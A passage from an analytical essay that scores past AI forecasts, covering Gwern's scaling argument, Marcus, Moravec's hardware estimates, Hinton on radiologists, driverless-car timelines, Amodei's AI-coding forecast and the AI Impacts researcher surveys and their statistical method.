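Gwern names five members of the small group. Hans Moravec built robots at Carnegie Mellon University, and Jürgen Schmidhuber had worked on neural networks for decades. Ilya Sutskever, one of AlexNet's three builders, co-founded OpenAI. Shane Legg co-founded the AI company DeepMind. Dario Amodei was then at OpenAI and later co-founded Anthropic.

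The conclusion does not follow from the first three steps alone, because people who have been wrong before can still know something. Gwern supplies the missing step near the start of the essay, claiming that AI researchers "would make the same public statements if the scaling hypothesis were true or not". If so, their statements are not evidence for or against the hypothesis.

Suppose a listener thinks powerful AI is equally likely to be near or far, and then hears an expert say that it is far. By Bayes' rule, how much the listener should update depends on how often experts say this in each case. If they say it 90% of the time either way, the listener should stay at 50%. If they say it 90% of the time when AI is far and 60% of the time when it is near, the odds that it is near fall to 0.6 to 0.9, which is a probability of 40%. A bad record is a reason to move the 90% and 60% figures closer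 together. Making them equal would mean believing that the experts' statements have no connection with the facts, and a few failed predictions can't establish that.

### What the critics wrote down

The essay dates the predictions of failure to 2014, 2015 and 2016, but the passage names no critic and gives no forecast that a reader could score. People who wrote articles about the limits of neural networks may also have been more sceptical than the median researcher. However, *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, an article from a newsletter that, unlike Gwern, expects AI to change society gradually, supports his general point, calling AI researchers' past predictions about AI abilities "pretty bad".

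The critic Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, has left a long written record. He argues that neural networks need to be combined with symbolic methods. In a 2012 New Yorker article, he wrote that deep learning was only part of the larger challenge of building intelligent machines. That claim has no deadline and is still unresolved, but some of his later claims are easier to check.

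| Date | What Marcus wrote | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| January 2020 | GPT-2 fails at simple everyday reasoning because predicting text does not produce understanding | GPT-3 passed several of his tests within months, and later models pass such tests easily |
| March 2022 | Deep learning "is hitting a wall" | GPT-4 brought large gains a year later |
| December 2022 | GPT-4 will still make things up and reason unreliably | Right |
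| December 2022 | Other software will not be able to rely on GPT-4's output | Right about reliability at first, but developers soon built many products that way |
| March 2024 | In 2024 there will be no massive advance, seven to ten models at GPT-4's level, price wars and no robust cure for made-up facts | Mostly right, though late in the year models trained to reason at length made large gains in mathematics and programming |

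Marcus was good at predicting which faults the next model would still have, but bad at predicting how much models would improve. His correct forecasts count for less than they seem to, because predicting that known faults will persist is close to the no-change baseline. They still count, because they would have helped someone deciding in early 2023 whether to let GPT-4 write legal briefs unchecked.

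The test questions that GPT-3 failed in 2020 are more damaging to Marcus's broader position. He took particular mistakes as evidence that the whole approach was unsound, and a larger model of the same kind then stopped making many of them. He could reply that he only ever offered the mistakes as illustrations. That may be so, but it leaves unclear which mistakes would count against his position if a model stopped making them.

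Marcus has partly answered this. In 2022 he offered Elon Musk a $100,000 bet on five things AI would not be able to do in 2029, including following the plot of a film, cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, and converting mathematical proofs from ordinary language into a form a computer can check. Marcus would lose if AI managed three of the five. He already appears to have lost on proofs, but cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen is a much harder test.

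The roboticist Rodney Brooks has been more systematic. He publishes dated predictions, such as that something will happen "no earlier than" a given year, and later marks each one as accurate, too pessimistic or too optimistic. Gwern accuses the critics of never doing this. However, Brooks grades his own predictions, and an independent judge might be stricter. He now counts some as accurate even though something resembling the predicted achievement arrived early, because in his view it was not what people had promised.

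### Yudkowsky's change of view

Some people did admit they had been wrong. Eliezer Yudkowsky has warned since the 2000s that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, but for much of that time he did not expect neural networks to produce such AI. In March 2023 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that he had not thought stacking more layers of transformers (the network design behind the GPT models) would lead all the way to general AI, and that GPT-4 had gone further than he expected. He agreed when Fridman asked whether his intuition had been wrong.

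Yudkowsky's admirers and critics still disagree about how large his error was. Gwern defends Yudkowsky by arguing that he never denied that neural networks could work. In Gwern's account, Yudkowsky mainly objected that nobody could see inside them well enough to make them safe, and he got the timing wrong. Others reply that preferring a safer approach is little use if no other approach had a chance of working.

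Yudkowsky is an interesting case for the argument about experts because he wrongly doubted neural networks, but his doubt did not lead him to think AI was safe or to reassure anyone that it was.

### Were the doubts reasonable?

The essay contains a good case for the doubters. Gwern recalls being "highly skeptical" of scaling from 2004, when nobody had a general learning method that improved with more computing power alone. Gwern estimates that everyone who believed in deep learning in 2010 could have fit in a medium-sized conference room, and their best results included reading handwritten digits with networks of one or two million parameters.

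Predicting text did not look like a promising route to intelligence. A model that predicted text perfectly would have to understand a great deal, but Gwern long found this argument too much like a magic trick, because it doesn't show what training such a model would require. Training might have needed more text than exists, or networks vastly larger than anyone could build. Or the model might have kept memorising facts without ever learning to reason. Nobody could rule out these possibilities just by thinking about them, so OpenAI had to spend several million dollars to find out.

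In 1999 the computer scientist Jim Gray joked that since supercomputers were approaching the power of the human brain, they should start to show intelligence any day now. He concluded that something fundamental was missing, and that existing software was not on track to pass the Turing test (holding a conversation that people cannot tell from a human one) within a decade. No software passed it in that time. Gwern answers that the missing ingredient was already known, but nobody would lend neural-network researchers a supercomputer for long enough to make it work. Both could be right. Gray's evidence showed that hardware alone was not enough, but not how much new thinking the software would need.

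This excuse gets weaker with time. A doubter in 2008 could point to decades of poor results. By 2016, image recognition, speech and games had seen four years of rapid gains, and a critic who gave the same reasons as in 2008 was ignoring them. Gwern has argued that some people changed their minds earlier than others because they were paying attention, reading the new papers and keeping a list of cases where a larger network had helped.

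### Moravec's forecast

Moravec is the most important name on Gwern's list because he published numbers and dates long in advance. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, starts from the retina, the layer of nerve cells at the back of the eye. It detects edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second. A robot's vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes

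1,000,000 × 10 × 100 = 1 billion instructions per second

The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 100 trillion instructions per second for the whole brain. Moravec expected home computers to reach that speed before 2030.

In 1998 an AI program typically had 500 million instructions per second to work with, so computers needed to become 200,000 times faster, which takes 17.6 doublings. If they doubled every year, as they were doing in the late 1990s, they would reach that speed in 2016. Doubling every 18 months gives 2024, and every two years gives 2033.

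Moravec's forecast has held up fairly well. In January 2025 the chip company Nvidia announced a $2,000 graphics card that it rated at about 105 trillion operations per second. After inflation, that price is roughly equal to his target of $1,000 in 1998. The comparison is generous to him, since a graphics card reaches that speed only on work that it can split into many parallel pieces, and an ordinary processor is still far slower. Moravec also expected components based on quantum interference to start taking over computer chips, but they didn't, and the chip industry kept improving the existing kind.

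The estimate could have been far off without ruining the forecast. In a published exchange about the paper, Anders Sandberg estimated the brain's speed in another way and got a figure 100 times higher. A factor of 100 is fewer than seven doublings, so using his figure would delay the predicted date by only 7 to 13 years.

Moravec's earlier forecasts were less impressive. *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004) describes how his views changed. The 1988 entry below is based on his book *Mind Children*.

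| Made in | Brain's speed (operations per second) | When computers would match it |
|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 1 trillion | About 1984, with a project on the scale of the Moon landings |
| Late 1970s | 1 trillion | About 2000, with as much effort as the weapons laboratories made |
| 1988 | 10 trillion | Before 2010 for $10 million, by 2030 for $1,000 |
| 1998 | 100 trillion | Before 2030 in a home computer |

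Moravec's first two dates depended on large projects that never happened, so they are not plain misses. Still, anyone who looked at his record in 1985 would have seen that his date for brain-like computers kept moving back. His 1988 forecast then did very well. He mentions that Virginia Tech connected 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million and got more than 10 trillion operations per second, several years ahead of the 2010 deadline.

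All of these are forecasts about hardware. People now often credit Moravec with a bolder one. Infobae's *En 1988 anticipó inteligencia artificial de nivel humano en 2028* (2026) reports that he foresaw human-level AI for 2028, and he told a reporter this summer that things were more or less on track. In *Rise of the Robots* (1999), however, he gave a later date, predicting a robot with human intellectual abilities by 2040. He also predicted that by 2010 there would be robots as big as people, with minds like a lizard's, that could dust, deliver packages and take out the garbage. Robot vacuum cleaners arrived in 2002, but the general household robot did not arrive by 2010. Moravec also expected reasoning to come last, built on good perception and movement, but computers learned to write essays before they could tidy a kitchen.

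He also had little faith in neural networks. In the 1998 exchange he wrote that more specialised designs seemed much better for robots. A year later he expected human-level reasoning to come from the descendants of theorem provers and expert systems, which are symbolic programs. Huxiu's *汉斯·莫拉维克* (2026) reports that he now admits this mistake, saying he had imagined programs made of modules that people write and had not foreseen how quickly neural networks would advance.

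Even the match between Moravec's dates and events may be partly luck. In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, Hanson (1998) objected that the examples of hardware-driven progress came from fields such as chess and speech recognition, which researchers already considered limited by computing power. He noted that other parts of AI might be limited by how much the programs knew. Moravec agreed that intelligence would need a vast store of knowledge and hoped that a growing robot industry would gather it, but much of it came from text people had put on the internet.

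Moravec's forecast also relied on the wrong price, that of a computer as fast as a brain. He thought AI would have to wait until such a computer was cheap. AlexNet is consistent with this, since its two graphics cards cost only about $500 each, but GPT-3 is not. Its training took about 3 × 10²³ operations, which would take a hundred years on Moravec's home computer running at 100 trillion operations per second. OpenAI did it in 2020 by spending roughly $5 million. Gwern (2026), in *30 Questions for Hans Moravec*, still calls the hardware forecast "remarkably accurate", but the page includes a question, suggested by an AI model, about which part of the forecast was right by accident.

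### How the five were chosen

Gwern selected the five after the fact, once GPT-3 had appeared. Some of them had committed themselves early. Legg is probably the best example, since he was already forecasting in 2009 that general AI would arrive in about 2028. But Gwern has since judged the group more harshly, writing that everyone except Legg was wrong about the prospects and timing of deep learning. In this later account, Moravec's dates tended to be too early, Amodei came late and had published little, and even Legg relied on discoveries about the brain that turned out not to matter much.

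The list also leaves out people who had similar ideas and failed. In the 1990s Hugo de Garis was building a machine from chips that imitated neurons, and he planned an artificial brain with a billion artificial neurons by 2001. He believed strongly in large neural networks, but the brain never worked. The list also omits some people whose forecasts still look good, such as Bostrom (1998), who argued from hardware trends in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* that superhuman AI would arrive in the first third of this century.

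A fair test would select forecasters by a rule, such as "everyone who published a hardware-based date for human-level AI before 2000", and then score all of them. Nobody seems to have done this for the believers in neural networks. Until someone does, the third premise supports only the weaker claim that a few people expected large gains from computing power and that the field was wrong to treat the idea as ridiculous.

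Gwern admits a further gap. Gwern asks whether anyone predicted, quantitatively, that this would happen where it did, and answers, "Not that I know of." OpenAI's researchers had predicted the loss well, but no one had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Gwern doesn't know what a model with a loss of 1.24 would be able to do, and knows of nobody who does.

### Which hypothesis gets the credit?

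"The neural-network approach" covers several claims, and the evidence for them is very uneven:

- Neural networks beat rival methods at recognising images and handling language once they have enough data and computing.
- Their loss falls smoothly and predictably as computing grows.
- As the loss falls, new and useful abilities appear.
- Making language models larger is enough, by itself, to reach general intelligence.

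The record since 2012 strongly supports the first three, although the timing of new abilities has been hard to predict. The fourth matters most for forecasts of general AI, and the pioneers of neural networks disagree about it.

Yann LeCun, who developed convolutional networks, has called large language models an "off-ramp" on the highway to human-level AI. He thinks a machine must learn how the physical world behaves, mostly from sources other than text. This view led him to make at least one bad forecast. In January 2022 he said that no text explains that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, and that even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn it. Within about a year, language models were correctly answering that the object would move. His wider claim may still be right, but his expertise did not prevent this error.

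Richard Sutton is harder to classify as a believer or a critic. His 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson" argues that general methods that use more computing keep beating methods that build in human knowledge, and supporters of scaling often quote it. Yet in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton said language models were the wrong approach because they imitate what people write and do not learn from the results of their own actions.

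In 2020, Gwern quoted Sutskever on the need for "conviction" that enough data and computing would work. In November 2025, Sutskever told Patel that 2020 to 2025 had been an age of scaling and that the field was returning to an age of research. He did not believe that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything. He later added that scaling would keep bringing improvements, but that something important would still be missing.

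Rapid progress since then doesn't settle the matter. Since late 2024 the leading companies have combined text prediction with large amounts of reinforcement learning, in which a model tries to solve problems and training strengthens whatever worked. Supporters of scaling can say this is still a simple method with more computing behind it, while Sutton can say that learning from results is what he had been asking for. Someone who gives extra weight to "the people who were right about neural networks" must still choose between them, and the successes of 2012 and 2020 don't help much with that.

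The list of five has the same problem. Gwern distinguishes a strong scaling hypothesis, that large simple networks will develop intelligence by themselves, from a weak one, that researchers must first design the right parts and can then enlarge them. OpenAI held the strong version, and Gwern criticises DeepMind, which Legg co-founded, for holding the weak one.

### Gwern's own forecasts

Gwern also forecast in the essay that few organisations would change their approach because of GPT-3, "much less kick off an 'arms race'", and that Google's laboratories in particular were too set in their ways to follow OpenAI until it was too late. *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (Gwern, 2022), written two years after GPT-3, already describes DeepMind and Google Brain as giving priority to scaling. The essay was more accurate on the technical side. Gwern imagined networks a hundred times larger that would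 learn from text, images and video together and act as agents on thousands of tasks, and wrote in a note added in 2025 that this is roughly what happened.

The 2022 review contained about a dozen predictions for the following two years, and Gwern later marked many of them. Computer-generated music arrived as predicted, and neural networks have largely taken over the analysis of tables of data, though specialists dispute this. A simpler design suggested as a possible replacement for the transformer is still inferior to it. The prediction that the largest vision models would stop being fooled by deliberately misleading images is still unproven. None of the predictions had a probability attached, so they can't be given Brier scores.

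Gwern's worst miss was expecting the large technology firms to be too afraid of bad publicity to let the public use their models directly. Six months later OpenAI released ChatGPT, and its rivals rushed to release their own chatbots. In the later note, Gwern calls this "the most important wrong prediction" but does not feel bad about it, arguing that nobody can foresee a shock of that kind. That defence is fair, but a critic from 2016 could say much the same about failing to foresee GPT-3.

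## Radiology, driverless cars and company leaders: forecasts by optimists

Gwern expected companies to keep AI away from the public longer than they did. Optimists about AI have more often made the opposite mistake, expecting machines to take over a job or a service years too soon. The most famous example comes from Geoffrey Hinton, who helped popularise backpropagation and build AlexNet, and whose record on neural networks was as good as anyone's.

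### Hinton and the radiologists

At a conference in Toronto in 2016, Hinton compared radiologists to a cartoon coyote that has run off a cliff and hasn't looked down. Inside Story quotes him as saying it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, though he added that it might take ten. He also said that "people should stop training radiologists now". The economist Joshua Gans, who was there, recalls that Richard Sutton and Yoshua Bengio were also on stage and that nobody objected. Gans separates the prediction from the advice, which is useful because both turned out badly, but one was worse than the other.

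On a narrow reading, the prediction came true almost at once. In *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, Deena Mousa describes CheXNet, a 2017 neural network trained on more than 100,000 chest X-rays that detected pneumonia more accurately than a panel of radiologists. Companies have since released programs that beat radiologists on benchmark tests for hundreds of diseases. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared more than 700 radiology models.

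The advice was bad. American training programmes offered a record 1,208 places in diagnostic radiology in 2025, and vacancy rates were the highest ever. Mousa gives radiologists' average income that year as $520,000, over 48% more than in 2015, while Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) gives $571,000. Consumer prices rose by more than a third over the decade, so the real gain on Mousa's figure was closer to a tenth. The Mayo Clinic, a large hospital group, has 400 radiologists, 55% more than in 2016, according to Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*. A medical graduate who ignored Hinton in 2016 would have finished the usual five years of training in 2021, Hinton's first deadline, and joined a profession that has since become short of staff.

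### Why a test score is not a job

Most radiology models do one task on one type of image, such as detecting lung nodules on chest scans. To cover a day's work, a radiologist would have to switch between dozens of them. About 60% of the models deal with stroke, breast cancer or lung cancer, which account for a minority of scans. Rare conditions are harder to cover because developers need many labelled examples to train a model. Developers also often leave blurred or ambiguous images out of the training data, so the models learn mostly from cases that doctors find easy. One radiologist told Mousa about a model that wrongly identifies surgical staples as bleeding.

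Accuracy can also fall by up to 20 percentage points when a model is used at another hospital with different equipment. Among models from 2024 whose developers reported the number of test sites, 38% were tested at only one hospital.

Hinton could have learned from the software for reading mammograms that the FDA approved in 1998, after trials in which doctors did better with it than without it. By 2010 American clinics were using such software on about 74% of mammograms. But when researchers examined 430,000 mammograms from 43 clinics, they found that the seven clinics with the software carried out 20% more biopsies and detected no more cancer. The software was far weaker than deep learning, so Hinton had some reason to discount the comparison, but part of the trouble was how doctors used it. In a 2004 experiment, specialists without the computer's prompts found 68% of the cancers, while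 specialists who saw the prompts found barely half. Many of them seem to have assumed that an image without a prompt showed no cancer.

Removing the doctor would avoid that problem but raise others. The FDA requires the maker of a fully autonomous system to show that it won't interpret scans it can't read reliably. Insurers are reluctant to cover diagnoses that no doctor has checked, because one faulty program could harm many patients. Some contracts exclude such diagnoses. Without that cover, a hospital can't afford to let software sign reports.

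A 2012 study of three hospitals found that staff radiologists spent 36% of their time interpreting images and the rest supervising scans, advising other doctors, teaching and doing similar work. If software took over all the interpretation, a hospital with 100 radiologists would need 64 to handle the same number of scans. But faster scans encourage doctors to order more of them. American imaging per insured patient rose by 60% from 2000 to 2008, as hospitals replaced film with digital systems. If the hospital's scans increased by the same percentage, it would need about 102 radiologists (64 × 1.6).

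This calculation depends heavily on the 36%. A reader of Mousa's article objected that many radiologists now work from home and do little except read scans. If interpretation takes up 90% of the job, the same software would reduce 100 radiologists to 10, and a 60% increase in scans would raise the number to only 16. For these radiologists, regulation and liability probably explain more of the delay than the variety of their work.

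In May 2025 Hinton acknowledged the mistake to the New York Times. AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists* reports that he said he had spoken too broadly, had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. He now expects AI and radiologists to work together, and The Decoder quotes him saying that AI makes radiologists "a whole lot more efficient". One Mayo Clinic tool saves a radiologist 15 to 30 minutes on each kidney image, according to The Star's *Your AI radiologist will not be with you soon* (2025).

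His correction of the prediction is reasonable, but nobody should stop training doctors because a program can do a third of their work. The correction also shows how much a forecast's score depends on the wording of the question. If "completely obvious" means 95%, Hinton's Brier score is 0.0025 on whether AI would beat radiologists on particular tests by 2021, and 0.90 on whether it would do their job.

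### Driverless cars

Car and taxi companies made more precise forecasts, with dates and sometimes quantities.

| Forecast | At the deadline | In December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| December 2015: Elon Musk expects Tesla to reach complete autonomy in about two years | Drivers had to supervise their Teslas at all times | Tesla runs driverless taxis in limited areas |
| August 2016: Ford plans to mass-produce cars without steering wheels or pedals for a ride service in 2021 | Ford had no such cars in service | Other companies run them; Ford gave up |
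| September 2016: John Zimmer of Lyft expects most Lyft rides to be in self-driving cars within five years | Nearly all Lyft rides had a human driver | Nearly all still do |
| April 2019: Musk expects over a million Tesla robotaxis on the road in 2020 | Tesla had none | Tesla has about 1,500 registered in Texas |

At the end of 2020, Waymo, a sister company of Google, ran the most advanced driverless car service in the United States. That October, it had opened rides with nobody at the wheel to the public in some suburbs of Phoenix.

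Waymo is now a substantial business. It operates in 15 markets and provides more than 500,000 paid rides a week, ten times as many as in May 2024, according to UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*. El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) reports from the company's figures that Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a driver by the end of June 2026. They had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. But nearly half of Waymo's miles in California are driven without a passenger, according to Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*.

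Tesla is smaller but growing quickly. Teslarati's *Tesla’s Cybercab fleet just had its biggest day ever* (2026) reports that the Texas register of driverless cars listed 1,507 Tesla vehicles in November, compared with Waymo's 1,321, though not every registered car carries passengers.

Anyone who decided in 2022, when Ford and Volkswagen closed their joint venture Argo AI, that driverless taxis would never work was therefore wrong too. Many of the optimists can say that they were merely early. A forecast is early if the event happens later than predicted but in roughly the way the forecaster described, and wrong if it never happens or happens in some other way. But without a limit on the delay, nobody could ever show that a forecast was wrong, so it helps to divide the actual wait by the predicted one.

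Ford predicted cars without steering wheels in about five years. Amazon's company Zoox began carrying the public in such cars in Las Vegas in September 2025, and Tesla followed a year later in Austin, according to Teslarati's *Tesla Cybercab without steering wheel and pedals expands public rides to Dallas* (2026). The industry therefore took a little under twice as long as Ford had expected. The forecast was early about the technology but wrong about Ford, which is what an investor would have cared about. Musk predicted complete autonomy in two years, and it took about ten, even if a taxi service in limited areas counts. He was further off in predicting a million robotaxis, which were to come from a software update to cars that customers already owned. Six years after the deadline this has not happened, and Tesla's Texas fleet is less than 1/600 of the million he predicted.

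The delay is partly due to the same cause as in radiology. A car can handle ordinary traffic well and still fail in situations it seldom meets, and a demonstration provides very little evidence about those. Human drivers in the areas where Waymo operates have one injury crash about every 265,000 miles. A prototype ten times as dangerous would still have a 96% chance of completing a 1,000-mile demonstration without an injury crash.

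Waymo's cars still encounter unusual situations. In November 2026, California banned them from freeways after two incidents. Three cars drove into a construction zone, and the next day another tried to get around police vehicles holding back traffic (Сега, *Waymo спря безпилотните таксита след инциденти*, 2026). Waymo then suspended freeway rides in all its markets.

The driverless-car forecasts are weaker evidence against believers in neural networks than Hinton's radiology forecast is. Early driverless systems used neural networks but also relied on a lot of hand-written code, and the forecasters were executives with cars or shares to sell.

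### Company leaders on AI-written code

Leaders of AI companies have a similar interest in optimism, but some also have a good record on scaling. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, is on Gwern's list of people who expected scaling to work. At a Council on Foreign Relations event in March 2025 (*CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*), he said he expected AI to be writing 90% of the code in three to six months, and that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where it writes essentially all of it. He added that programmers would still have to specify what they want, make the main design decisions and judge whether the result is secure. News reports often left out the "may" and these qualifications.

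Amodei did not say whose code he meant. ITPro's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's prediction about AI in software development* found that, across the industry, the 90% forecast had clearly failed by its deadline of September 2025. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* applied a more generous test by looking only at Amodei's own company, about seven months after the forecast. It estimated that AI wrote around 50% of the code that Anthropic's staff added to shared projects. The share was about 90% on a minority of teams, and perhaps close to that across the company if single-use scripts were counted. Amodei had said that the forecast was "absolutely true" within Anthropic, before qualifying this to "on many teams". Redwood Research was troubled mainly by his failure to admit that the forecast had been wrong.

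Redwood Research expected Anthropic to reach 90% after 9 to 15 months, which was about right. Fortune (2026) reports that in late January 2026, between ten and eleven months after the forecast, Boris Cherny, who runs Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, put the share at "pretty much 100%". So Amodei's forecast was several months too early for 90% and on time for "essentially all", at least at his own company. The blogger John Gruber had by March planned to make fun of the forecast, but in Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026) he concluded that AI may well have been writing 90% of all new lines of code, and that Amodei's remarks were wrong mainly in being "too facile".

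Forecasters can use the log score to estimate how much the miss should count. Redwood Research reads Amodei as giving about a 65% chance of success within six months, and so 35% to failure. A sceptic who gave failure 80% would have assigned the outcome about 2.3 times as much probability (0.8/0.35). A listener who had trusted the two equally should now favour the sceptic by roughly 70 to 30. One miss therefore justifies a small adjustment, and the sceptic would lose much of the advantage if he had also bet against "essentially all" within a year.

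An AI that writes 90% of the lines also does less than 90% of the work. Redwood Research guessed that engineers who had AI write that share of their code would be less than twice as productive, partly because AI makes it easy to produce code of little value. Amodei complained that people thought he had been wrong because Anthropic hadn't fired 90% of its engineers.

### Testing the six-to-eighteen-month rule

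Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. His rule of thumb is that what they expected in six months took six to eighteen months.

| Forecast | Predicted wait | Actual wait |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei, March 2025: AI writes 90% of code | 3–6 months | 7–11 months at Anthropic; probably about a year elsewhere |
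| Amodei, March 2025: AI may write essentially all code | 12 months | About 11 months at Anthropic; longer elsewhere |
| Mark Zuckerberg, April 2025: AI writes most of the code for some of Meta's AI projects | 12–18 months | Probably no longer than predicted |
| Musk, late 2024: AI is more intelligent than any single human | About 12 months | Not across the board after 24 months |
| Amodei, January 2025: AI is better than almost all humans at almost all things | Until 2026 or 2027 | Open |

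*2025 in AI predictions* records Zuckerberg's forecast, and Gizmodo reports Musk's and the last of Amodei's. The forecasts about code fit Todd's rule well. Musk's could still fit if the machine he predicted arrives by the end of 2027, but he gave no test for "more intelligent", so people will argue about the date whatever happens.

The rule has two weaknesses. Todd's review covers only 18 months, so a forecast that takes three years to come true would still be unfulfilled when it ended. The upper end of his range therefore partly reflects the length of his review. The rule also comes from a period of unusually fast progress, mostly in software. It would have failed for driverless cars, where what Musk expected in two years took ten.

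Amodei told Dwarkesh Patel in early 2026 that the underlying technology had advanced about as he expected, "plus or minus a year or two". That fairly summarizes his long-range views on scaling, but an error of a year or two is large for a forecast with a six-month deadline.

### Capability and use

Most of these optimists predicted AI's performance on tests better than its effects in the workplace. Hinton was right about AI detecting pneumonia on X-rays but wrong about what would happen to radiologists, and Amodei's forecast about lines of code written by AI was off by only months. The driverless-car forecasts are a partial exception, because the cars could not drive well enough in 2020. But hardly anyone had measured how the cars handled rare events, so the forecasters were extrapolating from demonstrations.

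In Asianet Newsable's *Sam Altman Admits Getting AI's Timeline Wrong* (August 2026), Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, recalls expecting GPT-4 to disrupt the software business very quickly in 2023 and says he underestimated the economy's "inertia". Companies kept buying from the same suppliers, and people kept using their tools in the same way. Andrej Karpathy, who helped found OpenAI and later led Tesla's self-driving team, puts more of the blame on the forecasters. He told Patel in 2025 that there was "over-prediction going on in the industry", and Understanding AI reports his view that the need to raise money pushes AI leaders into unrealistic promises. Both explanations are plausible, but they call for different corrections. Inertia would delay the use of AI whoever made the forecast, while a need for money should also inflate AI leaders' forecasts of what AI can do. The small errors in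 forecasts about code suggest that inertia matters more, though a handful of forecasts can't settle the question.

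## Surveys of AI researchers from 2016 to 2024

Ordinary researchers have less to gain from optimism than company leaders, who can also choose which forecasts to publicise. Surveys record researchers' forecasts before anyone knows the outcome, which avoids the after-the-fact selection behind Gwern's list of five. The longest series of surveys comes from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, which asked AI researchers nearly identical questions in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024.

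### Who answers

AI Impacts surveys people who have recently published at leading AI conferences. In 2016 and 2022 it drew them from two machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. In 2023 it added three more conferences and a journal, and contacted every author whose address it could find. Grace and colleagues report that 18,459 invitations reached a working address and 2,778 people replied, a response rate of 15%. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, to avoid disproportionately attracting people with strong views on AI's dangers. AI Impacts offered each respondent $50 because payment had increased replies in a trial.

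A low response rate does little harm if respondents and non-respondents hold similar views. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, describes a check on this for 2023. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia were 84% as likely to reply as the average, and those who did reply expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else. A representative sample would therefore have given a slightly earlier date. Sarma and colleagues worry about the opposite bias, since expert surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about their field. Both effects are probably small compared with the effect of question wording.

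### From three answers to one date

AI Impacts builds a probability curve for each respondent from three answers. Half of the respondents, chosen at random, estimate how many years it will take until there is a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) exists. The other half estimate the chance that it will arrive within 10, 20 and 40 years.

Let *F*ᵢ(*t*) be the probability that respondent *i* gives to HLMI arriving within *t* years. AI Impacts takes this curve from the gamma family, which has two adjustable numbers, a shape *k* and a scale *s*:

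*F*ᵢ(*t*) = ∫₀ᵗ *x*^(*k*−1) *e*^(−*x*/*s*) d*x* / (Γ(*k*) *s*^*k*)

The denominator, in which Γ is a standard mathematical function, only makes the curve level off at 100%. A computer picks the *k* and *s* that bring the curve closest to the three answers, judged by the sum of the squared gaps. The combined forecast is the average of all *n* curves:

*F*(*t*) = (1/*n*) × Σ *F*ᵢ(*t*)

The headline date is the year in which this average reaches 50%.

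A curve with two adjustable numbers usually can't match three answers exactly. Adamczewski (2024) reanalysed the 2023 data in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* and found some very poor fits. One respondent gave an event a 90% chance within 150 years, and the fitted curve implied 99.98%. But when Adamczewski used curves that match every answer, the combined result hardly changed.

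The averaging matters more. Suppose five researchers put the chance of HLMI by 2047 at 5%, 20%, 30%, 95% and 100%. The mean is 50%, so 2047 becomes the headline date, although none of the five gave 50% and the median answer is 30%. The survey's date is the year when the average probability reaches 50%, but people often describe it as the median expert's view.

### How the dates moved

| Survey | Even odds of HLMI | Years ahead | Even odds that machines can do all occupations |
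|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 | After 2121 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 38 | 2164 |
| October 2023 | 2047 | 24 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 18 | 2098 |

According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), AI Impacts did not publish the answers from the last round, held in December 2024, until September 2026. It had written to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies, about 10%. It analysed 1,580 of these after removing people it had invited by mistake.

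Between 2016 and 2022 the HLMI date moved by one year, although GPT-3 appeared in that period. It moved by 13 years in the next 14 months, when ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out, and by 5 years in the 14 months after that. The 2023 survey's wider pool of respondents doesn't explain the 13-year jump, because authors from the two original conferences gave much the same answers as the full sample. Researchers seem to have reacted much more to products that anyone could try than to the loss curves OpenAI published in 2020, much as vision researchers had waited for AlexNet before changing their views.

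Researchers' expectations about particular tasks hardly changed. For the 32 tasks that appeared in both the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the predicted date moved one year earlier on average, and for 11 of them it moved later. Near-term dates have less room to move, but it still seems unlikely that someone who estimated the HLMI date from the remaining tasks would move it 13 years earlier. Many respondents probably answered from a general impression of the field, which ChatGPT had changed.

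All three revisions made the date earlier. A forecaster who weighs evidence well should not be able to predict the direction of her next revision, and each year that passes without HLMI should by itself push the date a little later. Three revisions would all go the same way by chance one time in four, so this is only weak evidence that the researchers' dates have been too late all along.

### The same question in other words

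AI Impacts asks some respondents about occupations instead of tasks. They estimate when machines could be built to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. An occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, and the date for occupations should be no later than the date for HLMI. In 2023, respondents gave HLMI an even chance by 2047, but their even-chance date for automating all occupations was 69 years later, and they gave it only a 20% chance by 2051.

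Grace and colleagues do not know what causes the gap. Before answering the occupations question, respondents estimated dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and named a job they expected to be among the last automated (most often one in computing or mathematics). Thinking about particular jobs may make full automation look harder. The word "occupation" may also have made some people think of physical work. Others may have assumed that employers had to adopt the machines, although the question told them to consider only what was feasible. Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that no disaster would interrupt science.

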